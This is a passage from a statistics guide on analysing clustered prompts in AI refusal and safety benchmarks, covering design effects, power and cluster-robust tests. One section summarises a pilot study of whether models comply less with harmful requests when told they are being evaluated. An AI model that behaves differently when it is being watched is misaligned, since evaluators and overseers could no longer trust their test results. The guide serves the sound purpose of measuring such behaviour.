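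Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, simulated experiments in which every cluster contained observations from both conditions, such as treated and untreated cells from the same animal. When clusters differed only in their overall level, the false-positive rate did not rise, but an unpaired test became less powerful, by about 25% in one case with ten clusters and a small effect. When the effect averaged zero but varied between clusters, analyses that ignored this variation had false-positive rates that reached 20% to 50%, depending on the amount of variation and the size of the clusters.

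Kahan and Morris found no such inflation when therapists treated both groups of patients equally, and false positives stayed at about 5%. The results are compatible because their simulations gave the treatment the same effect under every therapist. In *Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials*, Edgar, Roberts and Sharples (2021) also regard the distinction between variation in outcomes and variation in the treatment effect as key in multi-hospital trials.

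Published values of ρ therefore need care when models are compared, because many describe a single model's scores. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The average ρ within a rule was 0.896 across 30 models, so the design effect was about 40 and the effective sample size only about 130. A 95% interval for a model's accuracy widened from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. The paper concludes that three leading models within one point of each other can't be told apart. This may be true, but the wide intervals don't establish it, because the effect of a rule that is equally hard for all three models cancels out when their scores are compared.

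An analyst who applies the ρ of raw outcomes to a paired comparison can even correct in the wrong direction. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, notes that comparisons between models are more precise when all the models answer the same prompts. Vierron and Giraudeau's *Design effect in multicenter studies* (2009) shows that pairing observations has a design effect of 1 − r compared with using two separate samples, where r is the correlation within a pair. In the 200-prompt example, pairing reduces the variance by about a quarter.

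The reduction disappears if A and B receive different prompts with different mixes of domains. In a worked example, Vierron and Giraudeau divide patients from ten hospitals into two groups, with ρ = 0.10 and a quarter of all patients in the first group. The design effect is 0.91 when every hospital has nearly the same split, 1.48 when the splits vary widely, and 4.28 when each hospital's patients are all in one group. Comparing attack success rates from two developers' reports, each based on its own prompts, is closer to the last two cases than to the first.

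Clustering has little effect on a paired comparison if B changes the rate by about the same number of points in every cluster, or if the clusters are so small that (m − 1)ρ is well below 1. But a constant change in percentage points is a strong assumption when rates are near zero. If B triples the odds of an answer in every domain, a rate of 1% rises by about 2 points to 3%, while a rate of 30% rises by about 26 points to 56%. The paired differences therefore correlate within domains even though B has the same effect on the odds everywhere.

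It is also risky to estimate ρ from the results and then drop the adjustment if the estimate looks small. Kahan and Morris warn that this kind of choice can itself inflate the false-positive rate, and they advise assuming ρ is not zero unless there is evidence or a strong reason to think otherwise.

### Power that comes from false positives

A test that ignores clustering often seems more powerful than one that accounts for it. In the 200-prompt example, if the domains are equal in size, ρ = 0.05 and the true gap is 11 points, a test that ignores clustering would reject the null hypothesis about 77% of the time, and a test with the correct standard error about 58% of the time. The earlier calculation, which assumed independent prompts, gave roughly 85%.

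The ordinary test gains the 19 extra points by rejecting more often whether or not a difference exists, not by being better at finding real differences. It rejects in 16% of cases where there is no difference. An analyst could get the same benefit from a valid test by raising its significance threshold from 5% to 16%. The power of two tests can be compared only when they have the same false-positive rate, so 58% is the figure to use for planning.

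### A limit that more prompts cannot raise

In terms of ρ, the between-domain and within-domain parts of the variance are

ρσ² / G + (1 − ρ)σ² / (Gm).

As m grows, only the second part shrinks and the variance approaches ρσ²/G, so the effective sample size approaches G/ρ and can't exceed it. With ten domains and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 10/0.05 = 200 independent prompts. Twenty prompts per domain give an effective sample size of 103, and 100 per domain give 168. If ρ were 0.15, the limit would be about 67.

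The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The 1.96 is the distance to the significance threshold, and the 0.84 puts 80% of the estimates beyond it. The following results assume a paired-difference variance of 0.25 and ρ = 0.05.

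| Design | Effective sample size | Smallest detectable difference, normal approximation | With t quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 domains of 20 prompts | 103 | 13.8 points | 15.5 points |
| 40 domains of 5 prompts | 167 | 10.9 points | 11.1 points |
| 10 domains, unlimited prompts | 200 | 9.9 points | 11.1 points |
| 200 independent prompts | 200 | 9.9 points | 10.0 points |

Spreading 200 prompts over 40 domains instead of 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference by about 3 points, assuming the new domains have about the same ρ as the old ones. Splitting each of the 10 domains into four subheadings would not help, because prompts under related subheadings would still tend to have correlated results.

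The third column treats the standard error as known, but the analyst has to estimate it from the variation between domains, and ten domains give a poor estimate. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of feedback on code edits, accounts for this by replacing 1.96 and 0.84 with quantiles of the t distribution, which are larger in small samples. Ten domains leave nine degrees of freedom, so the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.15, which produces the last column. The normal approximations are optimistic when there are few clusters, by almost 2 points in the first row.

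Methods that account for clustering can still produce too many false positives when there are few clusters. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports false-positive rates of about 8.5% and 18.5% for two standard methods, used without small-sample corrections, in simulated trials with six clusters. Even with 70 clusters, the rates were slightly above 5%.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with only 12 clusters, used simulation instead of standard power formulas, which would have substantially overstated its power. The study added a known effect to the data, regenerated the outcomes many times by resampling both cluster-level and individual variation, and looked for the effect size that the planned test detected 80% of the time. An evaluator could do the same with paired differences from an earlier benchmark run, although a simulation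 based on ten domains still depends on how typical those ten are.

A quick check can show whether a design is feasible at all. Let N be the number of independent prompts needed. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that a study with a fixed number of clusters can reach the required power only if that number exceeds Nρ. Their formula counts clusters in each arm of a trial, but the same algebra holds for the G clusters of a paired benchmark. If the check succeeds, the number of prompts needed per cluster is

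m = N(1 − ρ) / (G − Nρ).

Detecting a 10-point gap with 80% power and a variance of 0.25 requires about N = 196 independent prompts. When prompts cluster by domain, the number of domains must exceed Nρ. With ρ = 0.05, Nρ is 9.8, so ten domains are just enough in theory.

| Domains | Prompts per domain | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 987 | 9,870 |
| 12 | 86 | 1,032 |
| 20 | 19 | 380 |
| 40 | 7 | 280 |

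Adding two domains would reduce the number of prompts needed by almost 9,000. The same table shows that the ten-domain design is fragile. If ρ were 0.06 instead of 0.05, Nρ would be 11.8, and even unlimited prompts from ten domains would be too few.

Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005), in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, calculated the real power of a trial designed to have 80% power at ρ = 0.005 if ρ were actually 0.01. It was 70.8% with five clusters in each arm and 77.7% with 20, so having more clusters reduces the power lost by underestimating ρ. Interim estimates of ρ may also be unreliable. In one trial they cite, the estimate was 0.012 partway through and 0.031 at the end. An evaluator planning a benchmark should therefore calculate the required size for several plausible values of ρ.

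### Choosing the number of prompts

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to compare two models:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The model answers each question K_A times under A and K_B times under B. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the random part of a question's score, averaged across questions. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference, which excludes that random part.

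In Miller's example there is no randomness in the answers, ω² is 1/9 and δ is 3 points. The formula gives about 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new evaluations. The 1/9 seems to be a mistake, because he assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. That gives ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12 and about 727 questions.

Refusal benchmarks may need more than either figure, because a prompt with one answer per condition can only have a difference of −1, 0 or 1. With variance 0.25, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,180 independent prompts. If the prompts are grouped in domains of 20 with ρ = 0.05, it takes about 4,250, spread over more than 200 domains. The feasibility check requires at least 110 domains, so no benchmark with a few dozen could reach that precision for a claim about harmful requests in general.

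For clustered questions, Miller replaces each variance in the formula with a clustered version. If x is a question's true difference and x̄ is the average, the clustered version of ω² is

(1/n) × Σ over clusters of Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄),

where i and j both run over all the questions in a cluster. The terms with i = j add up to the ordinary variance. The others are positive on average when questions in the same cluster have similar differences, which makes the total larger. For equal clusters the result simplifies to the ordinary sample size multiplied by the design effect:

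n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the paired differences. Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data with many answers per question. An evaluator who uses only part of that data should draw whole clusters, since a random selection of single questions would break up the groups and hide much of their correlation.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

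Collecting several answers to each prompt adds another level of clustering, with answers inside prompts, prompts inside families and families inside domains. *Who Gets Named* collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, giving a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried roughly as much information about prompts in general as 407 independent answers.

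Miller warns against computing a standard error as if all the answers were independent. The usual solution is to average the answers to each prompt under each condition and treat the difference between the two averages as the prompt's single observation. Any clustering among the prompts still needs an adjustment.

Collecting more answers per prompt measures each prompt more precisely, but it doesn't add prompts or domains. Suppose the variance of 0.25 consists of 0.0125 from differences between domains, 0.0875 between prompts within a domain, and 0.15 from randomness in the answers. An evaluator with ten domains, 20 prompts per domain and one answer per prompt can collect five times as many responses in three ways.

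| Design | Responses per condition | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 domains × 20 prompts × 1 answer | 200 | 13.8 points |
| 10 domains × 20 prompts × 5 answers | 1,000 | 12.0 points |
| 10 domains × 100 prompts × 1 answer | 1,000 | 10.8 points |
| 50 domains × 20 prompts × 1 answer | 1,000 | 6.2 points |

These are also normal approximations. Repeated answers require no new prompts, but they are the weakest option here for a claim about harmful requests in general. They are more useful for a claim about the exact prompts in the benchmark.

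The value of ρ also depends on the number of answers per prompt. In this example it is 0.0125/0.25 = 0.05 with one answer. Averaging five answers reduces the random part of the variance to 0.03 and the total to 0.13, while the variance between domains stays at 0.0125, so ρ rises to about 0.10. A planner therefore can't apply a ρ from a study with one answer per prompt to averages of five.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per prompt, because relying on a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. This advice is more useful for labeling individual prompts as safe or unsafe for a given model than for estimating an average over many prompts, where the random variation in answers largely cancels.

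Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in each response but can increase the variance between prompts. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. Suppose that at the normal temperature the probability that the model answers rather than refuses is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. These probabilities have variance 1/12, and the randomness of a single response adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always answers prompts whose probability was above one half and always refuses the rest. The variance between prompts rises to 1/4, so the total for one response is unchanged, and repeated responses can no longer reduce it.

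Responses can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next word. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between repeated runs at this setting. This happened because small numerical differences from how the computer grouped the requests could change one word and everything after it. The refusal verdict flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

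Evaluators also have to say how they combine the answers to a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues generated 100 answers to each of 50 requests and found that every request had at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase. They point out that this 100% rate does not estimate the chance that a single response fails. Kaur finds a related ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

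### Rare harms and clean results

Models that refuse nearly everything are hard to compare even without clustering. Kaur calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and 18.7% for HarmBench, which Kaur counted as 400 prompts. None of the eight suites reached 80% power, which would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

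These figures come from a one-sided test on two separate samples, so they leave out the benefit of giving both models the same prompts. That benefit is greatest when the safer model answers only prompts that the other model also answers. The two models then disagree on 0.5% of prompts, always in the same direction. An exact one-sided test needs at least five such disagreements for significance at the 5% level, because four give a p-value of 1/16, or 6.25%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the expected number of disagreements is 2.6, and the chance of five or more is about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 1,350 prompts. Pairing therefore reduces the number of prompts needed by more than half in the best case, but AdvBench is still far too small.

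A benchmark that is too small for this comparison may still put a useful limit on one model's harm rate. If none of n independent prompts produces a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 520, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were 1%, all 520 prompts would be clean only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. Kaur calculates that if the true rate were 0.1%, a clean result would occur 59.4% of the time, so it would be very weak evidence against that rate.

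Clustering makes a clean result, one with no harmful answers, more likely by chance because it concentrates the harmful answers in fewer clusters. Suppose each cluster has its own harm rate P, with average p. The chance that a cluster of m prompts is clean is the average of (1 − P)^m. This function is convex when m is at least 2, so its average is larger than its value at the average rate, (1 − p)^m, whenever P varies. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of harmful answers, but more benchmarks have none and a few have many.

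A language model generated AdvBench's prompts in rounds of ten, so 52 clusters of ten make a convenient illustration. If all ten prompts in a cluster always had the same outcome, the chance of a clean result at a harm rate of 1% would be 0.99⁵² = 59%, compared with 0.5% for independent prompts. A clean result would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 5.6%, about ten times the bound for independent prompts.

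Weaker correlation has a smaller but still noticeable effect. The beta-binomial model lets each cluster's harm rate vary between 0 and 1 according to a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.10 and the same 52 clusters, it gives a 2.6% chance of a clean result at a harm rate of 1%, and an upper bound on the harm rate of about 0.82%. Dividing 520 by the design effect of 1.9 and treating the resulting 274 prompts as independent gives 6.4% and 1.09% instead. Kaur calls this shortcut a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects a variance and not the probability of a particular count, and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

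The ρ in these calculations is the correlation of the outcomes themselves, because a bound on one model's harm rate involves no second condition. The effect of a domain that the model always refuses does not cancel out the way it would in a paired comparison. The same benchmark can therefore need only a small correction when used to compare two models, but a much larger one when a developer cites a clean result as evidence that one model is safe.

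## Testing a difference in refusal when prompts are clustered

Suppose each of the ten domains in the 200-prompt example has 20 prompts. A domain's net difference is the number of its prompts that the model answers only under B minus the number it answers only under A. Let the ten net differences be

8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1.

The differences within domains add up to the 22 extra answers that make up the 11-point gap. B is worse than A in five domains, equal in two and slightly better in three. The ordinary paired standard error of 3.7 points would be the same however the 56 disagreements were spread across the domains, so it does not reflect this pattern.

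The tests below use the ten net differences to assess a claim that extends to domains outside the benchmark. They all assume that results from different clusters are independent, which MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call the key assumption in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. Outcomes within a cluster may depend on one another in any way, but if one jailbreak template appears in several domains, clustering by domain misses the correlation the template creates between them.

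### A standard error built from cluster totals

Let D be a cluster's net difference, m its number of prompts, and d̄ the average paired difference over all n prompts. With G clusters, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √[ G/(G − 1) × Σ (D − m d̄)² ],

where the sum runs over clusters. The squared terms are large when the paired differences within a cluster move together.

In the example, each domain would have a net difference of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 if the gap were the same everywhere. The squared deviations from 2.2 add up to 99.6, so

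SE = (1/200) × √(10/9 × 99.6) = 0.053, or 5.3 points.

The gap is 11/5.3 = 2.09 standard errors from zero. On a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, that gives p ≈ 0.066 and a 95% interval from about −1 to 23 points.

Miller gives the same formula for paired differences without the factor G/(G − 1), and uses 1.96 as the cut-off. His version gives a standard error of 5.0 points, p ≈ 0.027 and an interval from 1 to 21 points. Whether the difference is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on two corrections that many analysts would consider minor. The factor 10/9 is needed because d̄ comes from the same ten totals, which makes the deviations from it slightly too small. The t distribution allows for the error in the standard error, which is typically about a quarter of its value with ten normally distributed totals. Neither correction matters much in Miller's examples, which have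 hundreds of clusters, but an analysis of ten domains should include both.

The clustered standard error here is 1.43 times the naive one, which implies a ρ of about 0.056 for the paired differences. Miller measured the same ratio for Anthropic models on three reading and mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered / naive standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
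| MGSM (mathematics questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

If the clusters are treated as equal in size, these ratios imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. DROP also has the largest clusters, with about 16 questions per passage. Two benchmarks built from passages can therefore need very different corrections. MGSM is the most similar to a refusal benchmark with request families, since it repeats each question in ten languages. But these ratios are for the scores of single models. The ratio for a difference between two models could be lower, because difficulty that affects both models cancels out.

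MacKinnon and colleagues discuss the cluster jackknife as an alternative when clusters differ in size. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the gap, and adds up the squared changes from the original gap. The variance is (G − 1)/G times that sum. For ten equal domains the result is again exactly 5.3 points. With unequal domains it is usually larger than the result from the standard formula, because removing a big domain can change the average a lot. MacKinnon and colleagues say that in simulations the jackknife typically produces the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious.

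For a claim about new prompts from the same ten domains, the analyst clusters by the 50 request families and compares each family's total with its domain's average rather than the overall average. This removes the variation between domains and leaves 50 − 10 = 40 degrees of freedom. If each domain had five families of four prompts and ρ within families were 0.3, the standard error would be about 4.9 points and p would be about 0.03, compared with 0.066 for the wider claim.

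### Reducing each cluster to one number

For clusters of equal size, the calculation above is the same as an ordinary t-test on the ten domain gaps. An analyst can therefore average the paired differences within each cluster and treat the averages as the data. This method is easy to explain and to carry out correctly, but it gives every cluster equal weight. When clusters differ in size, it therefore tests the mean gap across domains rather than across prompts.

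*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for prompts that ask an image generator for scenes with an offensive meaning in one culture. A language model rated each prompt's harm from 0 to 10, once with a description of the relevant region and once without. The study compared harm ratings rather than refusals, but the clustering problem is the same because the 10,709 prompts came from only 1,452 documented symbols or practices, an average of 7.4 prompts each.

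Across all prompts, the regional description raised the rating by 0.82 points. Jang and colleagues then grouped the prompts into 1,410 clusters by the written explanation of their harm and tested the cluster averages. The gap was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.86, and 74% of clusters had a positive gap. The reported effect sizes imply that the standard error was about two and a half times the naive one. The gap remained statistically significant because it was still about 25 standard errors from zero.

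Smaller comparisons in the same study were less certain. The benchmark crosses six regions with ten kinds of harm, making 60 cells. After correction for running 60 tests, tests on individual prompts found a significant positive gap in 42 cells, while tests on cluster averages found a significant positive gap in 23 cells. The cell for hate in East Asia has 251 prompts but only 34 clusters. Its gap was 0.50, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.87, but the corrected p-value was 0.102. No cell had a significant gap in the opposite direction. An evaluator who reports attack success rates by domain should likewise expect a secure overall result but many uncertain domain results.

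### McNemar's test with clusters

McNemar's test divides the squared net difference, 22² = 484, by the number of disagreements, 56. The denominator is right when disagreements are independent and the conditions do not differ, because the expected square of each domain's net difference then equals its number of disagreements. A clustered version replaces that number with the squares the analyst actually observed:

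(ΣD)² / ΣD² = 484 / 148 = 3.27.

The squares add up to 148 instead of 56 because, within some domains, most disagreements go in the same direction. A statistic of 3.27 gives p ≈ 0.071 on a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

When clusters are equal in size, the 2003 test by the biostatistician Valerie Durkalski and co-authors reduces to this statistic. In general, their test first divides each cluster's net difference by its number of prompts, so every cluster has the same weight. Nancy Obuchowski's 1998 test keeps the totals, so large clusters count for more, and multiplies the statistic by (G − 1)/G. In the example, her test gives 2.94 and p ≈ 0.086.

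Durkalski's test compares refusal rates averaged over domains, and Obuchowski's compares rates pooled over all prompts. These rates can differ when domains contain different numbers of prompts, so an analyst should choose the test that matches the rate being claimed, not the one with the lower p-value.

Both tests take their p-values from a chi-squared distribution, which is accurate only with many clusters. They also measure variation around zero, the value under the null hypothesis, while the clustered standard error measures variation around the observed gap. This is why 3.27 is smaller than the squared t-statistic of 4.37. For equal clusters, either statistic can be calculated from the other, so they contain the same evidence. The p-values of 0.066 and 0.071 differ because the reference distributions differ.

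### Flipping the sign of each domain

An analyst can calculate, without an approximate distribution, how often chance alone would produce a total at least as far from zero as 22. If A and B are interchangeable, swapping their labels within a domain changes the sign of its net difference but not the size, so each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test keeps the ten sizes, tries every combination of signs, and counts how many totals are at least that far from zero.

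Two of the domains have a net difference of zero, which leaves eight differences whose signs can vary and 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. If all eight were positive, the total would be 8 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 28. Making a difference negative lowers the total by twice its size, so the total stays at 22 or more only if the sizes of the negative differences add up to at most 3.

| Sum of the negative sizes | Total | Combinations |
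|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 1 |
| 1 | 26 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 4 |

That makes 12 combinations, and another 12 give a total of −22 or lower. The p-value is 24/256, or 0.094.

The test is exact for any number of clusters if B makes no difference in any domain. To get a confidence interval, the analyst subtracts a hypothetical gap from every prompt's difference and repeats the test, doing this for a range of gaps. The interval contains the gaps that the test does not reject. For these data the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to about 23 points, slightly wider than the t interval.

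If the null hypothesis is only that the gap averages zero, with some domains up and others down, the sign-flip test also needs the domain gaps to be spread symmetrically around zero. Suppose B lowers the rate of refusal bypass by 5 points in 90% of domains and raises it by 45 points in the rest. The true average gap is zero, but a random sample of ten domains has a 35% chance of missing every domain where B is worse. If each domain had enough prompts to measure its gap precisely, that sample would show B as safer in all ten, and the sign-flip test would give p = 2/1,024. A t-test would fail in the same way, because no analysis of ten domains can correct for a rare kind of domain that the sample missed.

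The test can also produce only a limited set of p-values. When k domains have a nonzero net difference, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ. With five such domains the minimum is 0.0625, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which several of the studies in this section use, applies the same sign flips to the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes, so it is less sensitive to one extreme domain. In the example, its exact p-value is 28/256, or 0.109.

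### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap is a close relative of the sign-flip test that also works in regressions. For a simple average, the analyst draws a random sign for each cluster, multiplies all the paired differences in that cluster by it, and divides the recalculated gap by its recalculated clustered standard error to get a new t-statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of these t-statistics at least as far from zero as the original.

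For clusters of equal size, this procedure gives the same answer as the sign-flip test. Changing the signs does not change ΣD², which remains 148, and the squared t-statistic can be written as

t² = 9 (ΣD)² / (10 × 148 − (ΣD)²).

It rises whenever the total moves further from zero, so both methods rank the sign combinations in the same order. Using each of the 256 combinations once again gives 24/256, or 0.094. Software can still produce a different figure, because 8 of those 24 combinations tie exactly with the observed result. A program that counts only strictly larger values would report 16/256, or 0.0625.

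The methods differ when clusters are unequal or the analysis includes other variables. *Randomization Inference* (2024), a review of tests based on rearranging data, says its authors know of only one theoretical analysis of the wild cluster bootstrap for a small, fixed number of clusters. That analysis justifies the bootstrap through its link to sign changes, but it requires the other variables to have similar distributions in every cluster, which the review calls a rather restrictive condition. A plain average of paired differences has no other variables, so the condition matters mainly when an analyst adjusts for something like prompt length or language.

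*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method fails, even with an unlimited number of clusters, when the cluster totals have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. A benchmark with one enormous domain can raise a similar problem. In more ordinary cases, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap among the methods used for a clustered regression.

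### How far the answers differ

| Method | Result for the 11-point gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test, ignoring domains | statistic 8.64 | 0.003 |
| Miller's clustered standard error, normal cut-off | 5.0 points | 0.027 |
| Clustered standard error with 10/9, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 5.3 points | 0.066 |
| Durkalski's test | statistic 3.27 | 0.071 |
| Obuchowski's test | statistic 2.94 | 0.086 |
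| Sign-flip test or wild cluster bootstrap | 24 of 256 combinations | 0.094 |

The p-value changes most when the test accounts for domains at all. The last four methods make different approximations, but under each of them the evidence for a wider claim is suggestive and falls short of the usual threshold. Ties explain part of the gap between 0.066 and 0.094. If the sign-flip test counted each tied combination as a half, it would give 20/256, or 0.078.

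The rest reflects assumptions about the distribution of the domain totals. The t-test assumes they are normal, which ten totals are too few to confirm or rule out. The sign-flip test assumes only symmetry under the null hypothesis, so it is the safer choice when the two tests disagree. The disagreement matters little here because p-values of 0.066 and 0.094 are similar strengths of evidence.

### Resampling whole clusters

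The cluster bootstrap imitates drawing a new set of domains. The analyst draws ten domains at random from the ten in the benchmark, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a domain is drawn, the analyst includes all its prompts, with their outcomes under both A and B. The analyst then calculates the gap, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as a confidence interval. Resampling individual prompts would break up the domains and reproduce the naive standard error.

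In the example, the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 21 points and excludes zero, whereas the t interval includes it. The spread of the resampled gaps is 5.0 points, which matches the value from Miller's formula. So, like that formula, the bootstrap omits the factor 10/9 and makes no allowance for having few clusters. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, but it also works for quantities that have no convenient formula, such as a ratio of two attack success rates.

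Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, had enough clusters for the basic cluster bootstrap to work well. They measured how often three models declined to answer 900 questions about 176 images. The questions were unanswerable from the images, not harmful. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples drew images and kept every question about a selected image. InternVL3-8B's refusal rate was 26.6% without an instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence. Placing that instruction before the question raised the rate by 38.9 points (interval 35.6 to 42.2).

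One null result shows how little clustering can matter in a paired comparison. An instruction to refuse harmful requests changed the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by −1.6 points, with a cluster-adjusted interval from −4.1 to 1.0. The model switched from answering to refusing on 6.3% of questions and from refusing to answering on 7.9%. A calculation from these rates that ignores clustering gives almost the same interval, −4.1 to 0.9. Questions about the same image may well be similar in difficulty, but the instruction's effects on them seem to have been nearly independent. This doesn't show that the adjustment was unnecessary, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would make so little difference.

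With few clusters, analysts often use a studentised bootstrap, which compares t-statistics instead of gaps. For each resample they calculate

t* = (resampled gap − observed gap) / resampled standard error,

and the p-value is the share of t* values at least as far from zero as the original t-statistic. This accounts for error in the standard error, but it can break down when events are rare.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) ran into this problem in a May 2026 pilot, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. They used 20 requests, including some harmless ones, each in two wordings and three framings, with seven answers per version. One test compared OLMo-3-7B, an open model, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, to see whether that training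 had changed the effect of the evaluation framing.

Burnat and Davidson first fitted a logistic regression with standard errors clustered by request. They then drew 20 requests with replacement, kept all 84 answers to each selected request from both versions of the model, and refitted the regression. They repeated this 1,000 times. If a request came up twice in a resample, they labelled the copies as separate clusters. For refusal, the p-value rose only from 0.050 to 0.062. For harmful compliance, it rose from 0.025 to 0.18, after they excluded 26 resamples in which the regression failed.

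They nevertheless kept 0.025 as the main result for harmful compliance because the estimated effect was stable. It had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, and its median, −1.07, was close to the original −0.99. They attributed the problem to a small share of resamples with almost no variation in harmful compliance, where the standard error became erratic and produced extreme t-statistics. They described this as a known weakness of the bootstrap for rare events with few clusters.

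This criticism of the 0.18 is fair, but it doesn't make the 0.025 reliable. The original p-value also depends on a standard error from 20 clusters with few harmful answers, and it uses a normal distribution. A t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.037, and would raise the refusal result to about 0.065, close to its bootstrap value. The trained model gave only 10 harmful answers under the evaluation framing and 18 under the neutral one. A single request supplied 29 of its 48 harmful answers across all framings, and that request is absent from about 36% of resamples. A stable sign across resamples of the same 20 requests is weak evidence of how the model would answer other requests. The pilot is best read as leaving the question open, and Burnat and Davidson plan a study with 480 requests.

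A simpler test in the same pilot is easier to justify. It compared the trained model's harmful compliance when requests were framed as an evaluation and when they were framed as live user requests. Compliance was lower under the evaluation framing for six requests, higher for none, and unchanged for 14. Burnat and Davidson report p = 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test. With six nonzero clusters, the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so the difference is still significant at the 5% level, but it could not have been with only five such clusters.

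### Prompts with several labels

A prompt can have more than one label, as when a request concerns both fraud and cybercrime. A comparison of the two domains must then account for the prompts they share. The easiest way is to resample whole records, each with a prompt, its responses and all its labels. Whenever a record with both labels is drawn, it counts toward both refusal rates, which preserves the correlation between them.

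Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used this method on 1,250 prompts with human ratings for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Harmful prompts produced a response that was harmful in the same category 24.9% of the time for sexual content and 7.3% for hate. Resampling whole records 100,000 times gave an interval from 9.5 to 26.0 points for the difference, adjusted for three such comparisons. Resampling whole records made almost no difference here because no prompt was harmful in more than one category. The numbers of harmful prompts in the four categories add up to 854, the total number of harmful prompts.

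Keeping records whole mattered much more in a second experiment, where Hu and colleagues gave the same 600 public prompts to six models. The response was more harmful than the prompt in 5.9% of the 3,600 cases. They resampled each prompt together with its six responses, which gave an interval of 4.5% to 7.4%. Treating the 3,600 cases as independent would give 5.1% to 6.7%, just over half as wide. They compared pairs of models with exact McNemar tests, matching the responses by prompt. These tests handle the shared prompts correctly but treat the 600 prompts as independent of one another, so they do not account for request families.

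Whole-record resampling does not help when different prompts are correlated because they share a label. Suppose every prompt in a benchmark has a domain and a template, and both affect the outcome. The squared total in the clustered formula is a sum over pairs of prompts from the same cluster. An analyst who wants to allow for both groupings should include every pair that shares a domain, a template or both. Adding the variance clustered by domain to the variance clustered by template counts the pairs that share both twice, so the analyst subtracts them once:

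variance = variance by domain + variance by template − variance by domain and template together.

Econometricians call this two-way clustering, or multiway clustering when there are more than two groupings. It requires many groups of each kind. In small samples the variance estimate can be negative, and analysts then usually use the larger of the two one-way variances. HarmBench's text prompts have only three types, so a cautious analyst would use two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 4.30 standard errors. With so few types, it is better to treat them as fixed and report the gap separately for each. Two-way clustering is more useful for a benchmark with, say, 40 domains and 30 templates.

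### Choosing a method

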